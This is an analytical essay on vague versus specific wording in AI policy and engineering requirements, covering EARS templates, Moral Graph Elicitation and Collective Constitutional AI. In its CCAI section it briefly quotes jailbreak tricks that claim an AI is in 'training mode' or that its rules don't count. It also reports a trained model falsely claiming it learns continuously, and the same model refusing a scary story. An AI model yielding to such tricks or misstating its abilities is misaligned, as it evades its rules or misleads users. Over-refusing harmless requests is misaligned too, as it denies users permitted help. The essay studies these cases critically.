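Evidence from real participants is less favourable to vague wording than the students' remarks suggest. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by how much people disagree about whether it permits or prohibits particular cases. When all raters give a definite answer, a case scores 1 if they split evenly, 0.36 if nine out of ten agree, and 0 if they are unanimous. The score also rises when raters can't tell whether the policy applies, so it captures some abstraction as well as ambiguity.

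Using language models in place of the raters, they applied the measure to four Polis conversations, including the one about Uber in Taiwan. They expected ambiguous statements to win more support across opposing groups but found no stable association between ambiguity and such support. In data from the Habermas Machine experiments, participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity therefore seemed to weaken supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. If Agora's interviewees reacted the same way, masking a policy's meaning would lower its average support.

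This finding seriously challenges the idea that vague statements win votes, but doesn't disprove it. The comparison is observational and doesn't account for statement length. Dong and colleagues checked the simulated raters against people only on 20 university speech policies, where the rank correlation was a moderate 0.48. The measure can also miss one kind of empty statement, because a statement would count as perfectly unambiguous if everyone agreed that it permits everything. Finally, the people who wrote on Polis didn't see a support score change as they revised.

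Agora's predictions refer to 90 real people, so Ravi and colleagues could test this by asking those people to rate the first and last drafts of each policy. If the last drafts did no better than the first, the students had mostly learned how to raise the model's predictions. If they did better, scoring both drafts for specificity would show how much of the added support came with a loss of detail.

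## EARS: sentence templates for engineering requirements

The students who used Agora could obscure a policy's meaning without consequence, because nobody was going to carry the policy out. Engineers have less freedom when they write a requirement, a statement of what a product must do, because colleagues build the product from it and then test the product against it. To reduce vagueness, engineers have tried conditional templates. One of the best known is the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked on aircraft-engine control systems at Rolls-Royce, introduced in a 2009 paper of the same name. Organisations including Airbus, Bosch and NASA have since adopted it.

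### The general pattern and its variants

A full EARS sentence has four slots:

**While [precondition], when [trigger], the [system] shall [response].**

The precondition is a lasting state, such as being in flight, and the trigger is an event, such as a pilot's command. The clauses are in chronological order. The system has to respond only if the trigger occurs while the precondition holds. A writer can leave out the precondition, the trigger or both, but never the system or the response. The opening word shows which of five kinds of requirement the sentence is. The examples are adapted from the 2009 paper.

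| Kind | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The [system] shall [response]. | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event-driven | When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]. | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| State-driven | While [state], the [system] shall [response]. | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set minimum. |
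| Optional feature | Where [feature is present], the [system] shall [response]. | Where there is overspeed protection, the control system shall test it before dispatch. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]. | If the airspeed fault flag is set, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |

Writers can combine the keywords, so that a precondition changes how the system must respond to the same command. When a pilot commands reverse thrust on the ground, the control system must let the thrust reverser open. The same command in flight could be catastrophic, so a separate requirement, which starts with "while" and continues with "if", makes the system block it.

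EARS uses "if ... then" only for failures and other unwanted events. Mavin and colleagues had found that early requirements often omit such events, which leads to costly rework. They concede that whether behaviour is unwanted depends partly on viewpoint.

### The engine case study

The team tried the templates on CS-E 50, the part of the European certification rules for engines that applies most directly to control systems. Years of amendments had produced long paragraphs that mixed requirements with design advice and instructions for proving compliance. Engineers from several disciplines, including the company's expert on these rules, broke each clause into its parts and identified the requirements, some of which were only implied. They then rewrote each requirement in an EARS pattern, consulting safety and airworthiness specialists about what the rules intended.

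The study compares how often eight kinds of problem occurred before and after the rewriting:

| Problem | Meaning | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Too little precision, structure or detail | Fewer cases |
| Ambiguity | A word or phrase with more than one meaning | Fewer cases |
| Wordiness | More words than necessary | Fewer cases |
| Complexity | Compound requirements with tangled clauses | None |
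| Omission | Missing requirements, especially for unwanted behaviour | None found |
| Duplication | The same need stated twice | None |
| Inappropriate implementation | How to build the system instead of what it should do | None |
| Untestability | No way to prove the requirement true or false | None |

The engineers split compound requirements, which raised the number from 36 to 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. Multiplying the number of requirements by their average length gives about 1,330 words before and 1,200 after, so the text shrank by only about 9% even though the average requirement became 31% shorter.

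The paper plots the problem counts on a logarithmic scale without giving figures, so readers can't tell how far vagueness fell. It doesn't identify who did the counting, and Mavin and colleagues admit that classifying vagueness is a matter of opinion. The design also favoured the templates. The engineers adjusted them as they went along, so they were testing EARS on the text they had fitted it to. They also took steps to improve the requirements' meaning, which the paper doesn't describe. Experts who spent as long rewriting the requirements in ordinary prose might have removed many of the same problems.

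In one published example, EARS reduced a 32-word requirement, with many words about proving compliance through tests or analysis, to 12 words: "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." The new sentence is much easier to read, but it keeps the word "unacceptable" from the original, and whether an engine passes still depends on how that word is interpreted. Mavin and colleagues explain that high-level requirements are inherently somewhat vague, and that this is hard to fix before engineers make the accompanying design decisions. That seems right, and engineers can't make those decisions just by following a sentence template.

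Mavin (2012) later claimed in *Listen, Then Use EARS* that the templates' simplicity stops engineers from hiding behind ambiguous statements. The sentence about oscillations suggests that they can still hide behind vague ones. His other point, that writers have to understand what the system should do before they can describe it simply, is easier to defend.

### Later evaluations

Much of the research on such templates offers even less evidence. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found that most methods had no validation beyond illustrative examples.

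A larger study, *A Comparative Evaluation of Requirement Template Systems* (Großer, Rukavitsyna and Jürjens, 2023), does favour templates. It compared 249 free-text requirements from five projects with versions in five template systems. Four of the systems had only positive effects in all seven quality categories, and the effects were similar in size. A later summary, *Benchmarking Requirement Template Systems* (Großer, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025), lists EARS as one of the five and puts a rival, MASTeR, slightly ahead, but finds no clear winner.

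These quality scores are based on guidelines for writing requirements, so a requirement can score higher just for using the template. For example, *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests language models as checkers, has a criterion that a requirement follow an approved sentence pattern. A requirement can meet that criterion regardless of what fills the template's slots.

Templates also require substantial training. *Benchmarking requirement template systems*, the full journal article, found this in an experiment with 43 people, mostly students. It also found that understanding and writing requirements takes considerable knowledge of the subject. Participants in a public consultation usually lack the training and the time to get it.

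Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Requirements Engineering and Testing Utilizing EARS Notation*, gave ten engineers, managers and researchers a ten-minute tutorial and an hour to rewrite three security requirements. For a requirement that software warn the user about malware, five people used "when" and five used "if ... then"; one person used both. The most common difficulty was that the original requirements were incomplete. One requirement allowed only authorised devices to connect to a network, and a participant asked, "What happens if the device is not authorized". Trying to fill the template's slots had exposed a missing decision, and finding such gaps may be the most useful thing a template does.

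Rewriting a requirement can also lose part of its meaning. The version of this requirement that the researchers chose for testing requires the system to grant access when a device is authorised, but it omits the word "only", so a system that admits every device would satisfy it. The researchers did test an unauthorised device, but someone voting on the sentence alone wouldn't know that such devices must be refused. Before testing, they also had to replace "authorised" with a program signal that becomes true when the device's number is on a list.

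### Language models as rewriters and checkers

Rewriting by hand is slow, so researchers have begun using language models. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) uses EARS as one of three formats for extracting requirements from the documentation of machine-learning systems. In *Semi-Automated Requirement Refactoring for INCOSE Guideline Compliance*, Feneberger and Plösch (2026) warn that simply asking a model to improve requirements fixes some faults but creates others, and that models add redundant or false information.

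The most detailed results are for MASTeR, whose patterns for conditions are much like those in EARS. *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites a requirement, software and a second model check the result, and the first model revises it using their comments. Five specialists at an automotive software company rated rewritten requirements without being told that people had written some of them. They considered 69% of the human versions usable as written or after a few seconds' work, compared with 68% of the best model's versions without the checking step and 66% with it. The specialists accepted more of that model's versions unchanged when the system included the checks (57 of 103 instead of 49), but they also found more of them useless (16 instead of 11).

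The test material included CS-E 50, the text from the Rolls-Royce study. The specialists found two of nine human versions of its requirements usable with little or no work, compared with six of nine from the best model. Nine ratings are far too few for a ranking. But the human versions came from students and researchers, whereas the Rolls-Royce team included an expert on the regulation. The original success may therefore have been due more to the people using the template than to the template itself.

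When a checker objects that a requirement needs a specific value, Roßkothen and colleagues' system withholds the comment from the rewriting model, which might otherwise invent a number. That is sensible when an invented limit could end up in a car, but it means the system detects vague requirements without fixing them. A model drafting statements for a vote could instead propose a figure and let people accept or reject it, as long as nobody claims that participants had asked for that figure.

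### A worked example

A public consultation about an AI assistant might produce the statement "The assistant should handle sensitive topics responsibly." One possible EARS version is "While the account holder is under 18, when the user asks for a weight-loss diet, the assistant shall give no calorie target." At 124 characters, it would fit within Polis's length limit. The table shows the decisions the writer had to make and how a writer could avoid making them.

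| Slot | With content | Decision | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| While | the account holder is under 18 | Whether adults need the same protection | a conversation calls for care |
| When | the user asks for a weight-loss diet | Which topic is sensitive, and what sets off the rule | a sensitive topic comes up |
| The [system] | the assistant | Whether the assistant acts itself or a separate filter steps in | the relevant systems |
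| Shall | give no calorie target | Which help to withhold | respond responsibly |

The filler version reads "While a conversation calls for care, when a sensitive topic comes up, the relevant systems shall respond responsibly." It is 18 words long but conveys no more than the seven-word original, and both should score 0 on the specificity scale. The version with content would score 2.

EARS also encourages the writer to consider what could go wrong. For instance, if the assistant can't tell how old the user is, it has to treat the person either as a child or as an adult. Either choice will displease some participants, and the original statement let everyone avoid the question.

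A serious drawback of the specific version, though, is that it covers only one topic, while the original also applied to suicide, religion, medicine and much else. Covering all of these could take dozens of sentences, a far greater expansion than the engine rules needed. Participants would vote on each sentence separately and would probably reject the most contested ones, so the approved list could lack guidance on the topics where the assistant most needs it.

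### Why engineers meet less filler

The filler version fits the EARS pattern as well as the specific one does. Engineering discourages filler because people have to build and test what a requirement describes. A programmer can't make an assistant "respond responsibly" without asking what that means or guessing, and a tester has to know which answers count as failures. Both have a reason to send the sentence back. If they don't, the problem may surface later, when it costs more to fix. Mavin and colleagues hoped that clear requirements would help avoid lengthy negotiations and expensive alterations late in an engine programme.

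A consensus process often ends with a vote, and replacing "give no calorie target" with the vaguer "respond responsibly" may win support. The people who later have to act on the statement usually have no chance to send it back. They may not want to, because vague wording lets them do what they had already planned.

Engineers sometimes write for approval too. A regulation has to work for many manufacturers and many engines, which arguably makes it more like a consensus statement than a specification for one product. That may be partly why "unacceptable" remained in the rewritten CS-E 50. Vague wording does less harm there because specialists and advisory material can supply the missing standard later. Taiwan's Uber consultation similarly had meetings and lawmaking after the online vote.

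If nobody will fill in the details later, a consultation could borrow the engineers' tests as well as their templates. Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues wrote two tests for each of the three security requirements, such as one with an authorised device and one with an unauthorised device. An organiser could ask anyone who proposes a rule for an AI assistant to supply one conversation that follows the rule and one that breaks it. The organiser could then show both to voters. Someone who proposed "respond responsibly" would have to give an example of an irresponsible answer. Some statements would probably lose support, because people who agreed on the wording would find that they disagreed about the examples.

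## The moral graph: values tied to a named context

An EARS sentence names a situation and prescribes a response to it. Moral Graph Elicitation also ties its results to situations, but it collects what people think an AI model should pay attention to rather than what it should do. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult request and records what each person thinks matters in answering it. The participants then compare one another's values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 500 Americans, funded by OpenAI.

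*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* was partly a reaction to statements from Anthropic's public consultation on Polis, such as "The AI should be fun". The paper argues that a vote for such a statement doesn't show what the voter values, or whether two people who agree with it value the same thing.

### From an interview to a graph

Each participant picked one of three requests to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old son refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The rest took about 15 minutes:

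1. The participant wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. A chatbot running on GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old, asked follow-up questions. If the participant gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story about a time when the participant lived by it.
2. GPT-4 turned the conversation into a values card, with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. If an earlier participant's card seemed to mean the same, the participant saw that card instead.
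3. A language model wrote short contexts based on the requests, such as "When advising someone in distress".
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who used to choose by one card and now choose by another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser.
5. If most participants agreed that the person had, the software drew an arrow from the old card to the new one and labelled it with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

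In the moral graph, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first either clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to find the winning cards. Suppose one participant judges card A wiser than card B, and another judges card D wiser than card A. If the software only counted wins, A and D would tie with one each. PageRank passes B's support through A to D, and with its standard settings it gives D a score of 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18. D ranks far above B although nobody compared the two. This assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, an assumption the researchers say needs more research.

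### What a values card contains

The format is based on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that matter only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend might want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

The parenting request produced a card called "Igniting Curiosity", which says ChatGPT should try to spark genuine curiosity in the user and help them do the same for others. Its list includes "SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user" and "OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions". A competing card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists "ROLE MODELS that embody discipline" and "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline".

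This format is meant to exclude slogans because people can't look out for a slogan while making a choice. A participant who starts with "Abortion is murder" has to describe a choice of their own and what they noticed or worried about at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who started with a slogan.

The format also reduces ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, "honesty" becomes three cards: "Epistemic Humility" (matching claims to the evidence), "Honest Exchange" (avoiding misunderstandings and inviting the other person's view), and "Embodied Authenticity" (speaking from the heart even when it feels risky). People who would all have voted for "The AI should be honest" could discover that they want different things.

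A values card can follow the format and still be filler. An invented card called "Caring Guidance" might list "MOMENTS when care matters most", "OPPORTUNITIES to respond with wisdom" and "FEELINGS of trust that come from being understood". It has every part of a values card and isn't a slogan, but it would fit almost any answer.

### What the participants agreed on

The finished graph had 85 different cards and 100 arrows. These are the main survey results:

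| Question | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Did participants feel well represented by the process? | 89.1% |
| Did the card represent them well after the software had merged similar ones? | 95% |
| Did they learn something about other people's values? | 70.3% |
| Did they gain respect for the other participants? | 75.2% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also report an 89% figure for fairness, but they describe it in three ways. According to the paper's summary, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't win. In the results section, participants saw their own card beside one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% of those whose card had lost endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. The appendix's claim is the strongest, but the survey question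 in the results section doesn't support it, because a person can accept that their card lost fairly and still prefer it.

The high scores for representation are also weaker evidence than they look. People tend to accept general, favourable descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A card that a friendly chatbot has just written from someone's own stories could easily score well for this reason, even if it isn't specific.

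Participants seldom disagreed over which of two cards was wiser. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, counts 71 comparisons with enough votes. The researchers dropped only two of these for disagreement about the direction. They also had a rule for discarding comparisons whose answers were too scattered, but the report doesn't give the number discarded under that rule.

Several of the winning values favour helping users think for themselves:

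- For the parent, igniting curiosity beat instilling discipline.
- For someone confused about a choice, engaging with the confusion beat following their intuition.
- Helping users find mentors or explore their options beat giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and helping them think critically about those viewpoints beat both.
- Among the religious values for the abortion request, "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. It emphasises the user's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience.

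Another successful card was "Informed Autonomy". A software search found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and this was the most common card among them, at 22%. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. But those 60 conversations produced 20 different cards, and they trace the progress of only one.

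### Whether a model can act on a card

A card can help a model choose between two answers. ChatGPT could tell the parent to ban the computer until the homework is done, or to find out what the boy enjoys on the computer and connect it to his schoolwork. "Inspiring Discipline" supports the first answer and "Igniting Curiosity" supports the second, so the participants' verdict would affect which one ChatGPT gives. Both cards would score about 1 on the 0 to 3 specificity scale, and neither settles whether the parent should take the computer away if the boy still refuses.

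The individual lines on the cards vary a lot. The assessments in the table are illustrative.

| Line from a card | What a judge could check in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| "DOUBTS about the claim I'm making due to limits of the methods I used" | Whether the answer admits these doubts |
| "ROLE MODELS that embody discipline" | Whether the answer offers a role model, though almost anyone could qualify |
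| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | Whether the answer mentions consequences, but not whether it should warn or reassure |
| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | Very little, until someone decides what those beliefs require |
| "MOMENTS when the user's eyes light up with interest" | Nothing, in a text conversation |

Two of the four lines on the "Religious Adherence" card mostly repeat its instruction that "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs". Klingefjord and colleagues' claim that such lines are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid" is therefore too strong.

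A more serious problem is that the card never mentions Christians, although the participant accepted it only for Christian users. In the transcript, the participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl shouldn't have one. When the chatbot presented the card, the participant set the condition because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to the participant's values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. The participant refused again, the chatbot repeated its explanation, and the participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then thanked them for submitting their value.

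The chatbot's explanation was misleading, because *OpenAI x DFT* describes the goal as one model for people of every ideology and culture. The participant had explicitly limited when the value applies, and the process recorded the opposite of what they wanted for everyone outside that limit. Many people will prefer the card without the condition, since a chatbot that supported only Christian users would be unfair. A current model might handle the conversation better, but it would still have to put the condition in the instruction or the list, because a card has no slot for one.

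The paper demonstrates the cards in use once. One of the researchers chatted with GPT-4 about a child who didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, while software supplied relevant cards from the graph. For comparison, Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, selected principles from a constitution for a conversation on the same subject. Klingefjord and colleagues consider the principles too general to apply, but one principle calls for an answer that "does not offer medical advice", which a judge could check more easily than most lines on the cards. A better test would have several judges apply the same card to the same pairs of answers.

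### Who writes the contexts and where they apply

A language model, not the participants, derived the contexts from the three requests, and participants saw these contexts when they judged the stories. They could reject a story, but they couldn't use the vote to propose a better context or split one in two.

The contexts published in the paper and the earlier report overlap. The girl considering an abortion probably fits both "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make". The parent may fit both of these as well as "When motivation is an issue". If the winning values for two contexts lead to different answers, the context labels don't show which value to follow. In the Ritalin demonstration, a model wrote its own description of the current state of the conversation, and software matched this to the closest contexts in the graph. Where each value applies therefore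 depends on the model's description. Klingefjord and colleagues say that language models already identify contexts well, but they give no figures and don't report testing whether people would identify the same contexts.

An EARS precondition such as "While the account holder is under 18" is much easier to check than a context like "distress", which narrows the subject without clearly separating one case from another. An adviser can reasonably notice distress, but it has no threshold, so a nervous joke about an exam could qualify.

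One result also casts doubt on how much the situation influenced people's choices. In an additional step, participants saw cards from their own request mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones that would be wise to apply to theirs. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own request and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations, as they intended. But they also argue that values are "highly contextual", and if so, people should have favoured cards from their own request. The cards may be too general for it to matter which request they came from.

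On a more charitable reading, the software may already have removed cards that didn't fit, because it chose them partly for their similarity to the participant's own. Very different requests can also share a context, as when a frightened girl and an exhausted parent both may need an adviser who notices distress.

### Whether naming a situation helps before a vote

To compare the method with Polis, the researchers ran two Polis conversations, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's general invitation to choose rules for a chatbot, with 25 of the original seed statements. The other named the abortion request and asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response, with 25 opening messages from the interviews as seed statements. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every survey question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people trusted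 the process.

The Polis conversation about abortion is the most useful comparison because its participants knew the situation before they voted. The moral graph still did better than Polis, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from naming a situation. The personal interview, the cards and the stories could all have contributed. The survey measured how people felt about the process, so it can't show whether naming the situation made their statements more specific.

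Comparing the two Polis conversations would isolate the effect of a named situation better than anything in the paper, although their different seed statements would complicate this. Both conversations used the same platform and similar samples, and reports on both are public, so a coder could score their statements for specificity.

### The case for values over rules

The researchers replace rules with values, even though rules are easier to check. They argue that a rule is often one person's solution to one situation, while the value behind it can apply more widely. Someone might want ChatGPT to send the girl to her local religious leader because they think she needs advice from people with more life experience. If that leader is the person she is afraid of, the rule fails, but ChatGPT can still help her find another mentor. A model will also meet situations that no participant imagined.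 Nobody could write EARS sentences for all of them, but the model can at least start from a value.

They also argue that slogans create conflicts that the underlying values don't. "My body, my choice" and "Every life is precious" leave little room for agreement, but people on both sides may want the girl to understand her decision and have someone wise to talk to.

*OpenAI x DFT* says that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but that they agree much more when asked "a slightly more abstract question" about what the model should take into account. Much the same happened in Taiwan, where people who disagreed about whether Uber was safe agreed that safety was important. If the girl asks for the address of the nearest clinic, people who share the value of finding her a mentor may still disagree about whether ChatGPT should give it to her, a decision the value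 leaves to the model.

A platitude can win approval when people judge it on its own, but each arrow in a moral graph requires choosing one card over another. A preference for curiosity over discipline, for example, is a real choice that some parents will dislike. However, the winning card only has to seem wiser, and a broader card can seem wiser because it leaves less to object to. The researchers say they aim for values that are more comprehensive, not more general, and that the interview process keeps the cards at a similar level of detail, but they don't report scoring winners and losers for specificity. If voters slightly favour broader cards, PageRank could amplify that preference by passing support along a chain of small steps.

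The stories may have influenced the votes too. GPT-4 was told to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator feels exhausted by strict routines, talks to a friend about astronomy and discovers that learning doesn't have to be forced. A reader can agree that this adult became wiser without having decided what to tell the parent of a boy who won't do his homework. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by giving half the participants an equally appealing story in which someone drifts between hobbies and then discovers the value of discipline.

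### Later uses

Other proposals have since drawn on the idea. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) includes a "moral graph" method in a system for adapting a language model to one person's values. A graph for one person wouldn't need wording that suits everybody, which removes one reason for vagueness. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), on aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, cites Moral Graph Elicitation as a way to filter out slogans and find the criteria behind them.

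The original team planned to train a model on a larger graph. In their funding proposal on Manifund, they predicted that users would feel they were dealing with "an agent that has a sense of the moral situation it is in", and that such a model would give fewer bulleted lists and refusals. They based this prediction on experiments in which software retrieved cards for an existing model. The participants in the 2023 trial had never used a model trained on their graph. *OpenAI x DFT* warns that the participants' satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disagreed with.

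## Collective Constitutional AI: from public statements to principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, ran the consultation that partly prompted the moral graph. About 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) publishes participants' statements alongside the principles the team made from them, so readers can see how each step changed the wording.

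Constitutional AI trains a chatbot using a list of written principles. A grader model reads a prompt, two possible responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Many such choices then guide the chatbot's training. Each principle therefore has to work as an instruction for comparing two responses. Participants instead wrote statements in the form "The AI should ...", which the team thought would feel more natural.

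### From 1,127 statements to 275

The team recruited 1,002 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The team used a modified version of Polis that required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person, although the paper gives 34, which is the average per statement.

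The team supplied 21 seed statements as examples. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and made proposals that were out of scope. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds materially affected the final constitution, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. These two claims are in tension. If the examples showed people what kind of statement to write, they probably also showed how general it should be, and the example "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" set a low standard for specificity.

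The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements, which left 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that training couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's own account of the project, gives another example, a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Both proposals were more concrete than most of the principles that survived, and moderators rather than voters removed them. The reason for removing the first was sound for a chatbot that could only write replies, but an assistant with access to email could now report a crime.

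### What passed the consensus threshold

The team ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, here the product of the agreement rates in two opinion groups. Anthropic's existing constitution, which the team called the Standard constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They didn't base the cut-off on any view about how much support a rule needs. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723 and the median was 0.70, so slightly fewer than half the statements passed.

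A score of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in both groups, or 95% in one and 76% in the other, which leaves little room for a contested detail. A statement with 90% agreement in each group scores 0.81, but if an added detail lowers agreement by six percentage points in both, the score drops to 0.71 and the statement fails.

But the published examples of failed statements don't show that this happened. Four failed because too few participants agreed that AI should avoid giving advice, have emotions, be an ordained minister, or be trained without the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The statements about advice and the ministry are definite enough to test, but the one about emotions is vague. Two others failed because the groups disagreed about them. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both are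 as abstract as anything in the final constitution.

The seed statements support the same conclusion. The team tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Seven of those have no counterpart in the final constitution, including "The AI should act in support of democracy", and the eighth, about conspiracy theories, has only a partial one. Nine of the other 13 have a close match. Disagreement therefore explains the failures better than specificity does. The two are still connected, because a statement that puts liberty ahead of welfare specifies which should give way, whereas asking for a "respectful" AI involves no such trade-off.

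One fairly concrete seed statement was that the AI shouldn't act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice. It has no counterpart in the final constitution either. Anthropic's Standard constitution has a similar rule about medical advice but allows general questions about biology and medicine. Voters might have accepted the seed statement with that exception. None of the 75 final principles contains such an exception.

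However, a statement with concrete examples could pass. Under one of the final principles, the grader should avoid responses that suggest the AI is easily tricked into ignoring its rules, and the principle includes two examples of such tricks: claiming that the AI is in training mode and pretending that the rules don't count. The votes on all 275 statements are public, so scoring the statements for specificity would show whether detailed ones generally did worse.

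### What merging did to the statements

The researchers next merged statements that expressed similar ideas, so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic says the team also merged them because the Standard constitution's principles were denser and wordier than the public's, and it wanted to stay close to a style it knew worked in training.

Merging statements partly undid Polis's rule of one idea per statement. Participants had voted separately on whether the AI should say racist or sexist things, encourage racism, or discriminate based on race or sexual preference, but the final principle covers all three. Combining prohibitions that everyone accepts does little harm, but in other cases merging changed how much a statement required.

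The last step was to turn the merged statements into principles that begin "Choose the response that ...". The researchers' instruction to themselves was to change as little as possible. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which changes only the grammar. Here are four statements that changed more:

| Public wording | Final principle | What changed |
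|---|---|---|
| "Never sexually harass" | Choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | Moderators added the AI and its users. The final version makes users' perception the standard, and "never" becomes "least likely". |
| "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." | Choose the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" and doesn't deceive | Merging added a ban on deception. The final rewriting dropped "always" and "immediately". |
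| The AI should be able to ask for clarification if it is unsure what the question is. | Choose the response that asks for clarification if unsure, "or to better understand what is required" | The participant had supplied the condition. Merging added a broader reason for asking, so the condition no longer limits much. |
| The AI should perhaps present a warning to do outside research or not rely on it as the sole source. | Choose the response that does most to point users to other sources or to discourage them from relying on the AI alone | Merging with a similar statement removed the warning, which was the easiest part to check. |

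The rewriting added no new condition or case in any of the four rows. The only actors it added were the AI and its users, in the first row. In the other three, the final version is less definite than what a participant wrote. The researchers aimed to avoid imposing their own views, which adding detail would have done. But even minimal rewriting can remove content, for example by dropping the word "immediately".

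Part of the loss comes from the template. EARS requires a writer to name a trigger and a response, whereas "Choose the response that is most ..." only has room for a quality. A comparison also can't forbid anything outright, because the grader has to choose a response even if both conceal that they come from an AI. The team got around this in two principles by adding a sentence that begins "Do NOT choose". The added sentences prohibit showing users how to harm themselves and advising them on how to commit unlawful acts.

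A grader comparing two responses can always pick one, even when the principle has little content. The final constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most worthwhile". Both would score 0 on the specificity scale, but a grader can still apply them by using its own idea of what is good or worthwhile. On a generous count, about five of the 75 principles would score 2.

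Anthropic considered a template in which the grader would choose the response most consistent with a public statement, quoted word for word. The team rejected it because it departed from the style of the existing constitution. This template would have preserved the words "always" and "immediately", but it couldn't have made a vague statement more specific.

### What the trained model showed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on the Standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. They label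 the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The clearest difference was on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a principle about people with disabilities may explain the comparatively large drop in disability bias. That is possible, but Anthropic reports that bias about physical appearance also fell especially far, and no public principle mentions appearance.

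The individual replies are more informative about wording. One principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". Asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model began one. People who voted against scary chatbots were probably thinking of threats or of machines taking over, and may well have had no objection to ghost stories. The public statement was too general to separate these cases, so training determined how the model applied it.

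Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to be learning continuously. The Standard model correctly said that it didn't learn from conversations. The template may have made this problem worse, because a participant who wants an AI to improve is asking for a change in the system, but a grader comparing two replies can reward only the appearance of improvement.

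Huang and colleagues also asked the public model whether it agreed with the principle about not providing information without high confidence. They count its reply as agreement because it endorses accuracy, but the model then wrote, "Withholding or qualifying information simply due to lower confidence could limit transparency", which is close to rejecting the principle. Two of the researchers designed the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these replies show what can happen but not how often it does.

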